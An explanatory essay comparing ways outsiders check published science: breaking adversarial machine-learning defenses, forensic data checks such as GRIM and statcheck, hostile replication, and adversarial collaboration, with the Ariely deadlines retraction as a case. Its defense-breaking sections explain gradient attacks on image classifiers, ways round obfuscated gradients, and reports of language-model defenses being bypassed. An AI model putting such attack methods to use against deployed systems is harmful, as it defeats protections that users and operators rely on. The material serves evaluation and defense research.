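# Outside scrutiny in science: breaking machine learning defenses compared with data sleuthing, hostile replication and adversarial collaboration

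## What kinds of outside scrutiny do published results face?

Outside scrutiny happens when people who had no part in producing a published result check it. It usually starts after the journal's own checks are finished, and most of it is uninvited. Security researchers attack each other's methods, economists rerun each other's regressions, and unpaid readers search old papers for numbers and images that cannot be right. Occasionally, two rival camps agree to settle a dispute with a single experiment.

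Outside scrutiny can work very quickly. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper for its 2024 meeting on SABRE, a method meant to keep image and speech recognition accurate when somebody tampers with the inputs. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how a Google DeepMind researcher who had no part in the work changed one line of the authors' released code and reduced the method's accuracy under attack to zero. The authors responded with a modified version, then with two more within a month of his going public, and he broke those too.

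It can also go very slowly. A well-known psychology paper on deadlines and procrastination came out in 2002 and collected nearly 1,000 citations. Its journal retracted it on 2 September 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports, after a repeat of one experiment failed and a team of bloggers found signs that somebody had tampered with the original data. (A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper.)

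The two cases also differ in the kind of problem reported. Carlini traced SABRE's first failure to a bug in the code that tested it. The bloggers allege research misconduct, which most formal definitions limit to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Those definitions exclude honest error, however much damage it does.

### Classifiers, attacks and threat models

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Its builders show it many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, rather than writing its rules by hand.

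An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier answer wrongly. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes that the change to a picture can be too small for a person to notice. People might still see a cat when the classifier reports a dog. An attack is a procedure for finding these inputs, and the most common kind uses a calculation from training. Training software computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each of the program's internal numbers to reduce its error. An attacker computes the gradient for the pixels instead and changes each one slightly in the direction that increases the error. The attacker repeats this many times, reducing the changes whenever the picture differs too much from the original.

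A defense is a method whose authors claim that it keeps a machine learning model correct, or safe, when somebody chooses the inputs to make it fail. For image classifiers the claim has an exact form, which Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, give in one sentence. Take a picture x with true label y. The classifier f should satisfy

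$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

where δ is the attacker's change and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common choice for ε is 8/255. Since digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, that allows the attacker roughly eight steps per pixel.

The words "for every δ" are what make defenses so hard to test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to doing such tests properly, write one standard measure of robustness as

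$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here D measures how far the altered picture x′ is from the original, and L measures the size of the model's error. The formula takes the worst permitted alteration of each picture and averages the resulting errors over all pictures. Researchers usually can't compute that maximum, so they use the worst alteration their own attack found. A weak attack therefore makes a defense look strong. Likewise, a better attack can only lower the published robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs the model still gets right under attack. SABRE's test had this fault because its code gave the attack a poor substitute for the true gradient, so the attack searched aimlessly and failed.

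Carlini and his co-authors want defenses tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the particular defense. Ready-made attacks are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses. They write in their guide that a test without adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility".

No defense can stop an attacker who may do anything, such as swapping the picture for a different one. Authors therefore state a threat model, which sets limits on what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The goal might be any error, or only the error that matters, such as classifying a malicious program as harmless. The limit on changes is often the ε above. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the answers. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial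 Examples*, altered images to fool publicly available models and found that the same images also misled commercial systems whose internals they had never seen. The 2019 guide tells authors to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have followed the same rule since the nineteenth century, keeping only the key secret.

Critics must also work within the defense's threat model, because a break shows that a published defense fails under the conditions in which its authors said it would hold. If they claim robustness to changes of total size 1.5 by one measure of distance, the guide is explicit that an attack exceeding 1.5 by that measure is not a break, even if its changes are small by some other measure. Such an attack may still be useful. The first version of the attack by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues violated this rule because a bug allowed changes ten times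 larger than the defense's stated bound. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's authors, found the bug. The corrected attack stayed within the bound and still cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on a standard set of small photographs.

These limits are harder to write down for language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined than the old image problems, and harder both to solve and to evaluate. One example is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers in order to copy its abilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes a defense that works well under one threat model but fails under another, where the copier only has to add a one-token prefix (a token is a short piece of text). Two defenses without stated threat models cannot be compared,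 since each may assume a different attacker.

### Running a study again

Outside computer security, researchers usually scrutinise findings about the world, and they use different terms. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published economics and political science, defines its terms in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). A claim is computationally reproducible if other researchers get the same results from the original data and protocols. It is robust if the results hold under other reasonable decisions about how to analyse the same data. It is replicable if researchers get the same results with new data.

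Each property has its own test. If a paper claims that a training scheme raised wages by 5%, someone reproducing it runs the authors' code on the authors' data and checks whether the result is still 5%. In a robustness check, they keep the data but change the analysis, for example by leaving out a few extreme earners, adding a control variable, or calculating the margin of error differently. A replication needs new data, perhaps from a later survey or a different group of workers. Hyndman and Bisin (2026) replicated the deadlines paper in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, with new participants enrolled at a large American public university.

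Passing one of these tests is little evidence that a result would pass the others. For example, rerunning an analysis on invented data can reproduce the published results exactly. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) regenerated every published result of one of the deadlines experiments from an old spreadsheet. They took the match as confirmation that they had the right file, then argued that somebody had altered the grades in it.

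A hostile replication is a reproduction, robustness check or replication by someone who doubts the result and works without the authors' cooperation. "Hostile" describes the critic's starting point, and the two sides may still correspond politely. Most of the Institute's own work does not fit this description. Only 3.6% of its teams said they had picked a paper because they expected its main results to fail. The Institute tells teams to test claims, not topple them, because a critic who tries enough alternative analyses will probably find one in which the effect disappears, and can then report only that one. The Institute calls this reverse specification searching, and it mirrors what authors do when they try analyses until one shows an effect. The value of a hostile replication therefore depends on whether its changes to the analysis were reasonable.

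### Checking the record, and testing together

A forensic check tests whether the reported numbers or images could have come from the study a paper describes, not whether the finding is true. The people who do these checks are often called data sleuths. They search published papers for signs of error or fabrication, usually without pay or invitation.

Carlini made a check of this kind on SABRE before he worked with the code. The paper reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same flat gray. No classifier could then do better than guess, so the reported figure had to be wrong, whatever the explanation.

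An anomaly in published data can have an innocent explanation. When Simonsohn and colleagues first noticed that final grades in the deadlines spreadsheet did not follow from their components, they listed several such possibilities, including an instructor's discretion and a scrambled file, which they say has twice happened to one of them. They concluded that there had been fraud only after considering further evidence, including the pattern of the changes.

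Unlike the other kinds of scrutiny above, adversarial collaboration requires the authors' consent. Researchers who disagree design a study together and fix their predictions before they collect any data. They then have little ground to complain that the test was unfair, since they helped choose it and wrote down what it would show.

The table sets the four forms side by side. A "positive finding" here is one that goes against the published claim.

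| Form of scrutiny | What is the test? | What does the critic need? | Do the authors take part? | What does a positive finding show? | Does it imply wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense breaking | Whether a defense holds under its own threat model | The code or trained model, or a description good enough to rebuild it | Not necessarily; some answer questions or revise the code | At least one permitted attack gets through, so the claimed robustness is too high | No |
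| Forensic check | Whether the numbers or images could have come from the study described | Sometimes only the paper; for deeper checks, the raw data or original images | No, though sleuths may ask them for data or comment | The record and the described study do not match | Not by itself; error and fabrication can look alike at first |
| Hostile replication | Whether the result reappears from the same data, under other reasonable analyses, or in new data | The original data and code, or the means to collect new data | No | A mistake in the analysis, a result that hangs on particular choices, or an effect that did not recur | No |
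| Adversarial collaboration | A prediction on which the rivals disagree | A willing opponent, an agreed design and new data | Yes, as joint designers | One side's prediction failed in a test that it had accepted | No |

The findings also differ in how conclusive they are. A few well-chosen changes to an image can disprove the claim that a defense withstands every permitted change, and anyone with the code can rerun the test. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the new sample may have differed by chance, or the new participants may really be different from the original ones.

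### What peer review does not check

Journals and conferences have their own filter, peer review, in which an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists and asks for their opinion before deciding whether to publish it. These reviewers usually cannot catch a broken test script or impossible data in a spreadsheet, because they see only the manuscript.

*Meta-Research* reports a survey of 322 journal editors in five disciplines. Of the editors who answered its question about data sharing, only 12% said that their journal required authors to post their data in a trusted repository, and another 57% said that it encouraged sharing without requiring it. Of the 210 editors with a clear view, 95% would support a reviewer who asked to see the raw data, although about one in six of these would first want a compelling reason. Few would make acceptance depend on the authors providing it unless their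 journal already required sharing. Only about a fifth of the journals approached took part, and the editors were describing what they would do, so actual practice may well be less supportive of such requests.

Someone also has to think to ask for the data or code. *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, a small interview study, found that most participants who had reviewed papers did not ask for either when the conference did not require it. One said, "if the conference is not asking then why should I ask to share?" Instead, they read the methods section carefully and asked questions if it was unclear.

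*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* calls access to data and code a "crucial advantage" over ordinary review because it lets people find coding errors and decisions that the article never mentions. For example, the SABRE paper described its defense as robust to adaptive attacks, and Carlini learned only from the code and from correspondence with its authors that they had never tried one. Most reviewers have no such correspondence, and only 6% of the editors in the survey said that their journal encouraged dialogue between reviewers and authors.

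Missing materials cannot fully explain why these problems were overlooked. The paper itself reported the impossible 93%, and one of its tables showed the model doing better under attack than without one. Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a screenshot of the paper and the checklist from the 2019 guide, and it identified both problems.

Most of the economics and political science journals in the Institute's project now employ a data editor, who reruns the analysis of accepted papers to check that it reproduces the reported numbers. This check would not have exposed the deadlines paper, because its numbers did reproduce, at least in the experiment with the altered grades. In 2001, a reviewer had reasonably asked for one more analysis of that experiment, and Simonsohn and colleagues conclude that somebody changed the data to satisfy the request. To the best of their knowledge, even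 the paper's second author had never had access to the data.

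## How is a published defense broken, and how often does it happen?

Someone trying to break a defense reads the manuscript, as a reviewer does, and then runs the code. For example, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a small change inside an image classifier and reported that it made attacks much harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke this defense and described how they did it, from the first reading of the paper to the final attack.

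### One break, step by step

The first step in breaking a defense is to find out exactly what its authors claim. The classifier in this case is a neural network, which passes a picture through a series of layers, each turning one long list of numbers into another. Between layers, a simple rule called the activation function determines which numbers go through. The usual rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Xiao and colleagues instead used k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest numbers in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept the top tenth.

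Under this rule, a tiny change to the picture can alter which numbers are in the top tenth. The next layer then receives a different set of numbers, and the classifier's output jumps. A gradient only describes smooth changes, so an attacker can no longer use it as a guide. Xiao and colleagues intended this effect and write that their function "purposely invalidates" the gradient.

Their threat model was a white-box attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 (about 8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes, and combined it with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the builders attack the model while they train it and teach it the right labels for the altered pictures. The combination was 50.7% accurate under the most damaging of their attacks, compared with 43.6% for adversarial training with ReLU.

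The attacker's objective is the maximum inside the robustness measure given earlier, here for a single picture and a limit on each pixel:

$$\max_{x'} L\big(f(x'),y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The usual gradient attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and each of its steps is:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

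The sign of the gradient determines whether the attacker raises or lowers each pixel value, and α is the size of the change. Proj then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For example, if ε is 8/255, α is 2/255 and a pixel starts at a brightness of 100 out of 255, then as long as its gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there.

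Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the released model for 400 steps, where the original test had used 40. The error swung up and down instead of climbing, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. So they plotted the error while moving a picture very slightly in a random direction. The plot showed flat stretches with sudden jumps, although the largest change on it was only 0.1%. An attacker who computes the gradient on a flat stretch learns nothing about the next jump, and so can't tell which direction will raise the error.

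*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had already named this problem. A defense has obfuscated gradients if its design leaves an attacker without a usable gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. Attackers have several ways around this. If one step of the defense has no gradient, they can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient and keep the real step for everything else. If the defense alters its input at random, they can average the gradient over many runs. If the calculation is so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes, they can rewrite the problem to avoid it. Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that authors can check for themselves. One is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack, which should not happen because a white-box attacker can do everything that a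 black-box attacker can.

Xiao and colleagues knew this work and argued that k-WTA was different. They knew of no smooth approximation to it, and thought that the errors in any such approximation would accumulate from layer to layer. They also checked for the warning sign and did not find it, since their black-box attacks did worse than their white-box ones. However, their black-box attacks used images prepared on a separate network, in the hope that these would also fool the defended one. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they are a weak test of a claim of 50% accuracy. The original tests did not include attacks that repeatedly query the defended model itself.

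Tramèr and colleagues based their adapted attack on that gap. At each step, they used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average gradient over a neighborhood of the picture, rather than using the gradient at one point. They took 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per picture. This takes a lot of computation, but a threat model of this kind doesn't limit the attacker's computing time.

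The attack kept its changes within 8/255 and cut accuracy from the claimed 50% to 0.16%. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 13.1% to zero. The defense had therefore made adversarial training less effective. Tramèr and colleagues saw this with several defenses. They explain that a model learns from the adversarial examples found during training, so if the defense prevents that search from finding strong ones, the model never learns to resist them.

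### Four surveys

A single case like this one can't show how common such failures are, but several groups have attacked many defenses at once, beginning with Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The largest collection in the table comes from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They ran the same automatic attacks on every model instead of designing a new attack for each. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the leading machine learning conferences.

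| Survey | What they attacked | How they chose it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples | The first seven papers released on the subject | They evaded all ten, but call one "not completely broken" |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defenses | Papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof | Seven relied on obfuscated gradients; they broke six fully and one partly |
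| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defenses | Recent papers at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea | They circumvented all thirteen |
| Croce and Hein | More than 50 models from 35 papers | Papers proposing robust models at recent leading conferences | Accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and more than 10% below it for 13 models |

The 2017 survey shows how easily authors can mistake a quirk of their test data for a property of adversarial examples. One detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial pictures of handwritten digits. The difference came from the borders of the pictures, which are almost always blank in the originals and carry faint marks after a standard attack. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed, even against an attacker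 who did not know a detector was in use. The one detector that partly survived ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged any picture that got unstable answers. Fooling the network on CIFAR-10 took about five times as much distortion with this detector as without it, though people still could not see the change.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" (2018) proposed resizing and padding each picture at random before classifying it, and described an attack over a large number of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over samples of the choices instead, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Their count of seven broken defenses includes one method whose developers told Athalye's group that they had intended it only as a way to characterize and detect adversarial examples, not as a defense. Against another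 of the seven, the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet all thirteen defenses they tested failed, often because the authors had reused an adaptive attack designed for an older defense.

One of the thirteen defenses added random noise to each picture and rejected the picture if the classifier's scores shifted too much. The defense's original evaluation included an attack that allowed for the noise, but that attack also made the classifier unusually confident, which the defense could detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a genuine picture from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that picture's. After they allowed for the noise as well, the detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero.

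Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups that had published the thirteen defenses before submitting their own paper. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply to the first message.

The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports getting past twelve recent defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack.

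### Why these are not failure rates

People who write these surveys choose what to attack, and they have good reason to choose defenses that are prominent or look breakable, so we can't conclude from thirteen breaks in thirteen attempts that every defense fails.

Tramèr and colleagues say that they did not choose defenses by result, and that they published their evaluation of every defense they initially selected. I see no reason to doubt this, but their reasons for selecting defenses suggest that they often expected to break them. They chose k-WTA because its success would have contradicted earlier work on obfuscated gradients. They chose the noise-based detector because it relied on what they call "a common misconception". They also kept only one defense from any group that they expected to fail in the same way, so the thirteen are closer to a set of distinct ideas than to a representative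 sample of papers.

The 2018 survey is harder to fault on this point because it covers every defense of a certain kind at one conference, but there were only nine. Even if those nine were a random sample of such defenses, seven failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 40% to 97% (a standard 95% interval). The survey also left out two defenses with mathematical proofs, which were the most likely to survive.

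Some biases may instead lower the measured break rate. Three of the surveys drew on leading conferences, where reviewers had already judged the work sound, and defenses published elsewhere may be weaker. Nobody knows how many researchers have tried to break a defense, failed and never written it up.

Croce and Hein offer the best check on the smaller surveys. Their tool, AutoAttack, combines two improved versions of PGD with another white-box attack and a black-box one, and doesn't have to be adjusted for each model. Almost every published figure was too high, but only about a quarter of the models lost more than 10%. Whether defenses "usually fail" therefore depends on what counts as failure. Any permitted attack that pushes accuracy below the published figure refutes that figure, but a loss of two points is far smaller than the collapse of k-WTA.

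A quarter is probably an underestimate of serious failures, because AutoAttack is not adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied, and they insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein don't really disagree, since they offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense. They do so because even authors who try to follow the published guidelines can get their own evaluation wrong. AutoAttack soon became a common way to measure robustness. By the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard *RobustBench* covered more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate.

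A break also refutes a particular claim rather than the idea behind it. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness. A defense that fails against a white-box attacker, who can see inside the model, might still help against an attacker who cannot. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines this question for nine defenses.

### Which defenses have held up?

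The image surveys are old, but the problem they describe persists. In 2024 Carlini reported a bug in SABRE's test that also deprived the attack of a usable gradient. In 2026 Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues successfully attacked commercial systems using only basic techniques known for more than a decade, and they call visual robustness "still largely unsolved". Their result shows that deployed models remain vulnerable, but not that any particular defense has failed.

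Adversarial training is the main empirical method that has survived the surveys. Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018 and could not invalidate the claims made for it, and in 2020 Croce and Hein counted it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated. It survived partly because the claims were modest. In the 2018 tests, an adversarially trained model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at the usual perturbation limit of about 8/255, so it misclassified more than half the images. A related defense in the same survey also survived, but its claimed accuracy was only 16% at half that limit.

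Adversarial training also has drawbacks. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it reduced a ReLU network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.9% to 83.5%. A model trained against one kind of change may also have little resistance to another. For example, training against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel gives only partial protection against attacks that limit a different measure of distance.

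A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the classifier's answer. A better attack cannot overturn a correct proof, so a critic has to find an error in the proof or the code, or show that the threat model is unrealistic.

The most flexible version is randomized smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and the most common label wins. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the change that it can withstand. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the guaranteed distance as

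$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning label's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The distance r is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.25 and the shares are 90% and 10%, r is about 0.32. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it about 1.7 by the same measure, far outside the guarantee. Because the vote is a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

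Cullen and colleagues think that users expect too much of these certificates. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer will not change, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be certified every time. If an attacker altered the picture before it reached the classifier, the certificate can protect the wrong answer. The usual guarantees also don't cover rotation. These limits don't refute the mathematics, and the protection is real if the original answer was correct and the attacker stays within the certified distance.

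The more practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Randomized smoothing has to run the model many times for each picture. Methods that give exact guarantees track every possible change through every layer. This takes more time and memory as the model grows, and it usually requires special training and a restricted model design. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large.

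## How do data sleuths detect impossible numbers?

Someone attacking a classifier can run it millions of times, but a data sleuth usually can't rerun the experiment and often has only the published paper. Still, the numbers in a paper have to be consistent with one another and with the kind of data they came from, so a sleuth can find some problems with arithmetic alone. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reviews the main methods sleuths use in psychology.

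### Averages that cannot exist

The simplest of these checks is GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which the data sleuths Nick Brown and James Heathers devised. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the average was 3.47. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives an average of 3.46 after rounding, and the next possible total, 98, gives exactly 3.50, so the average cannot be 3.47.

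More generally, the possible averages of N whole numbers are 1/N apart, while papers usually report averages in steps of 0.01. With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so an average that someone made up without considering this has about a 72% chance of failing the test. The test gets weaker as the group grows, and it is useless above 100 people.

GRIM raises a false alarm when the sleuth has misunderstood how the average was calculated. If each person's score was the average of four answers, there were 112 answers in total, and 389/112 does round to 3.47. The paper may also have given the wrong group size, since 104/30 rounds to 3.47 too. Rounding can also cause a false alarm, because some software rounds 0.125 up and some rounds it down. *Statistical heartburn*, a critique of four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, accepted values rounded either way.

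Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on articles from several psychology journals. According to Crone and Green, about half of the articles Brown and Heathers examined had at least one impossible average, and 20% had more than one. Most of these are probably careless mistakes rather than fabrication, because only about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct in the anonymous surveys that Crone and Green cite.

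An impossible average also does not necessarily change the conclusion. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review that pools animal studies of a plant compound, found potential inconsistencies in seven of the eleven studies it could test with GRIM. Excluding those seven did not materially change the pooled results. This is only mildly reassuring, because results invented to agree with earlier studies would not change the pooled results much either.

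A related test, GRIMMER, checks the standard deviation, which measures how far the answers typically lie from their average. For N answers with average m, the standard deviation s satisfies

$$s^2 = \frac{\sum x_i^2 - N m^2}{N-1}$$

If the 28 whole-number answers add up to 98, the variance is (Σx² − 343)/27. The square of a whole number is odd only when the number is odd, so the squares, like the answers, must add up to an even number. A sum of squares of 400 gives a standard deviation of 1.45, and the next possible sum, 402, gives 1.48. A paper that reported 1.46 or 1.47 would therefore be wrong. The critics of the four Cornell papers used GRIM, GRIMMER and other checks to find at least 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities.

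### Rebuilding the answers

Some combinations of average and standard deviation are possible but would require very odd data. The program SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) looks for data sets that fit the reported figures. It starts with invented answers that have the right average, then adjusts them until the standard deviation also matches.

For example, suppose the 28 mood ratings had an average of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 2.90. Any set of answers that fits must have exactly 25 people at 1 or 7 and three in between. Such a split might be believable for a question about abortion, but it would be strange for one about mood.

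The best-known use of SPRITE was on another Cornell study, which reported how many carrots children aged three to five had eaten. The reported average and standard deviation implied that some children had eaten 46 or more. After these checks and investigations by others, journals retracted 15 of the lab's papers.

SPRITE's output is easy to overinterpret. The program finds one data set that fits, but there may be many others that look more natural. The result also depends on the limits the user sets, so a sleuth who assumes a scale from 1 to 7 when the actual scale ran from 0 to 10 will reconstruct the wrong data. Its developers advise against using SPRITE alone and against treating every distribution that isn't bell-shaped as suspicious.

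### Recalculating p-values

Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size or the number of groups) and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so a program can recalculate it. Statcheck does this for any result in the American Psychological Association's standard format.

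*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports the results of running statcheck on a large part of the field's literature. Of 16,695 articles with usable results, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In 12.9%, there was a gross inconsistency, where the recalculated value fell on the other side of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The rates for individual p-values were lower, at 9.7% inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so, because one article can report many tests.

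Some of those were false alarms. A one-sided test gives half the usual p-value, and authors who correct for having run many tests may report a larger one. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that statcheck finds more than 83% of real inconsistencies (its sensitivity) and leaves alone more than 96% of consistent results (its specificity). If the true figures were exactly 83% and 96%, nearly 40% of the p-values flagged in the large survey would have been correct. The actual share is probably lower, but someone still needs to check a flagged paper before concluding that it contains an error.

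An inconsistent p-value can have an innocent cause. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles, after setting aside an article in which all 15 tests of one kind were inconsistent. One of those 15 tests had a statistic of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and a reported p-value of .002, but statcheck calculated a p-value of 1. The researchers suspected that the article gave the wrong degrees of freedom. That seems likely, because 9.8 with one degree of freedom does give .002. If so, only the reported degrees of freedom were wrong, and the error didn't affect the article's conclusion.

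### Numbers that are too alike

People who invent data often forget how much real data varies by chance. Uri Simonsohn of Data Colada published a test based on this in 2013. He had noticed a psychology paper by Lawrence Sanna in which the groups had quite different averages but almost identical standard deviations.

Even if several groups come from populations with the same spread, their measured standard deviations will differ by chance. The typical error in a standard deviation s from n people is about s/√(2n). With 20 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, that is about 4, so reported values of 25.1, 25.2 and 25.1 should make a reader suspicious. Simonsohn measured how much Sanna's reported standard deviations varied compared with the error expected from sampling, then simulated the study 100,000 times. According to Crone and Green, only 0.015% of the simulations produced standard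 deviations as similar as Sanna's. For a paper by another psychologist, Dirk Smeesters, the figure was 0.021%.

Taken alone, these probabilities overstate the case, because Simonsohn tested papers that already looked suspicious to him. A coincidence that happens once in 5,000 papers will turn up somewhere in a literature of many thousands. He therefore also needed to see whether such similarity was normal in comparable studies that nobody suspected. Smeesters admitted to his university that he had left out data to reach statistical significance. He said he had lost the data when a home computer failed, so the university could not check whether he had also invented some. Sanna left his university, and journals retracted five of his papers.

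John Carlisle, a British anesthetist, applied similar reasoning to medical trials. In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients get the treatment. The paper's first table usually compares the groups' age, weight and blood pressure before treatment. Since only chance has separated the groups, a p-value calculated for each row should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Carlisle's test combines the rows and checks whether the p-values bunch near 1, which means the groups are too alike, or near 0, which means they are too different. If a table had ten independent rows, the chance that every p-value exceeded 0.5 would be 1 in 1,024.

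There are several ways to combine p-values. One that Crone and Green describe, for results that should show no effect, is

$$-2\sum_i \ln(1-p_i)$$

which grows as the p-values approach 1. In their example, three p-values of .918, .920 and .911 give 14.89, and chance alone would produce a total this high only 2.1% of the time.

Honest trials can fail Carlisle's test too. The rows of a baseline table are rarely independent, since heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so one chance result can make the groups look alike on several rows. Groups can also look too similar because the trial deliberately balanced them on age or sex. If a paper mislabels standard errors as standard deviations, ordinary differences between the groups will look enormous, because standard errors are much smaller. Groups can also differ too much if a trial randomized whole clinics instead of patients. A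 low score is therefore a good reason to ask for the patient records, but not to accuse anyone.

### The deadlines paper

A sleuth who has the raw data can do much more. The best recent example is Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's deadlines paper in *Psychological Science*.

In March 2006 Kyle Hyndman, a graduate student, asked for the paper's data. Wertenbroch says he then asked Ariely to share them. On 20 April Hyndman received three spreadsheets from Ariely's MIT email address, covering a pilot study and the paper's two main experiments. Hyndman later told Retraction Watch that he had only wanted to look at the data of an influential paper in his field, but over the years he grew more concerned about them.

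One oddity in Study 2 was visible without the spreadsheets. Participants had three weeks to proofread three texts, each with 100 errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Hyndman and his co-author, Alberto Bisin, applied this rule to the averages in the published figure and found that the payments did not match and that many participants should have lost money. When they asked about this in 2014, Ariely replied that as far as he remembered the problem had never come up. Neither author had the instructions for the experiment.

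In August 2023, Hyndman sent the files to the Data Colada team, who looked at them briefly but were busy with a lawsuit that the Harvard professor Francesca Gino had brought against them. Hyndman and Bisin went ahead with a replication of Study 2.

The original study had 60 participants in three groups of 20. One group had a deadline every week, another chose its own deadlines and the third had to hand everything in on the last day. People with weekly deadlines made 136.1 corrections on average, compared with 71.1 for people with only the final deadline. The paper also reported that the weekly group was late less often and earned more.

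The new study, *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, had 124 participants and found none of this. A draft from April 2025 gives the F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. They were 0.18 for corrections, 0.35 for lateness and 0.22 for pay, where a value of at least 3.07 would have been statistically significant. An earlier run with 120 people gave nearly the same results.

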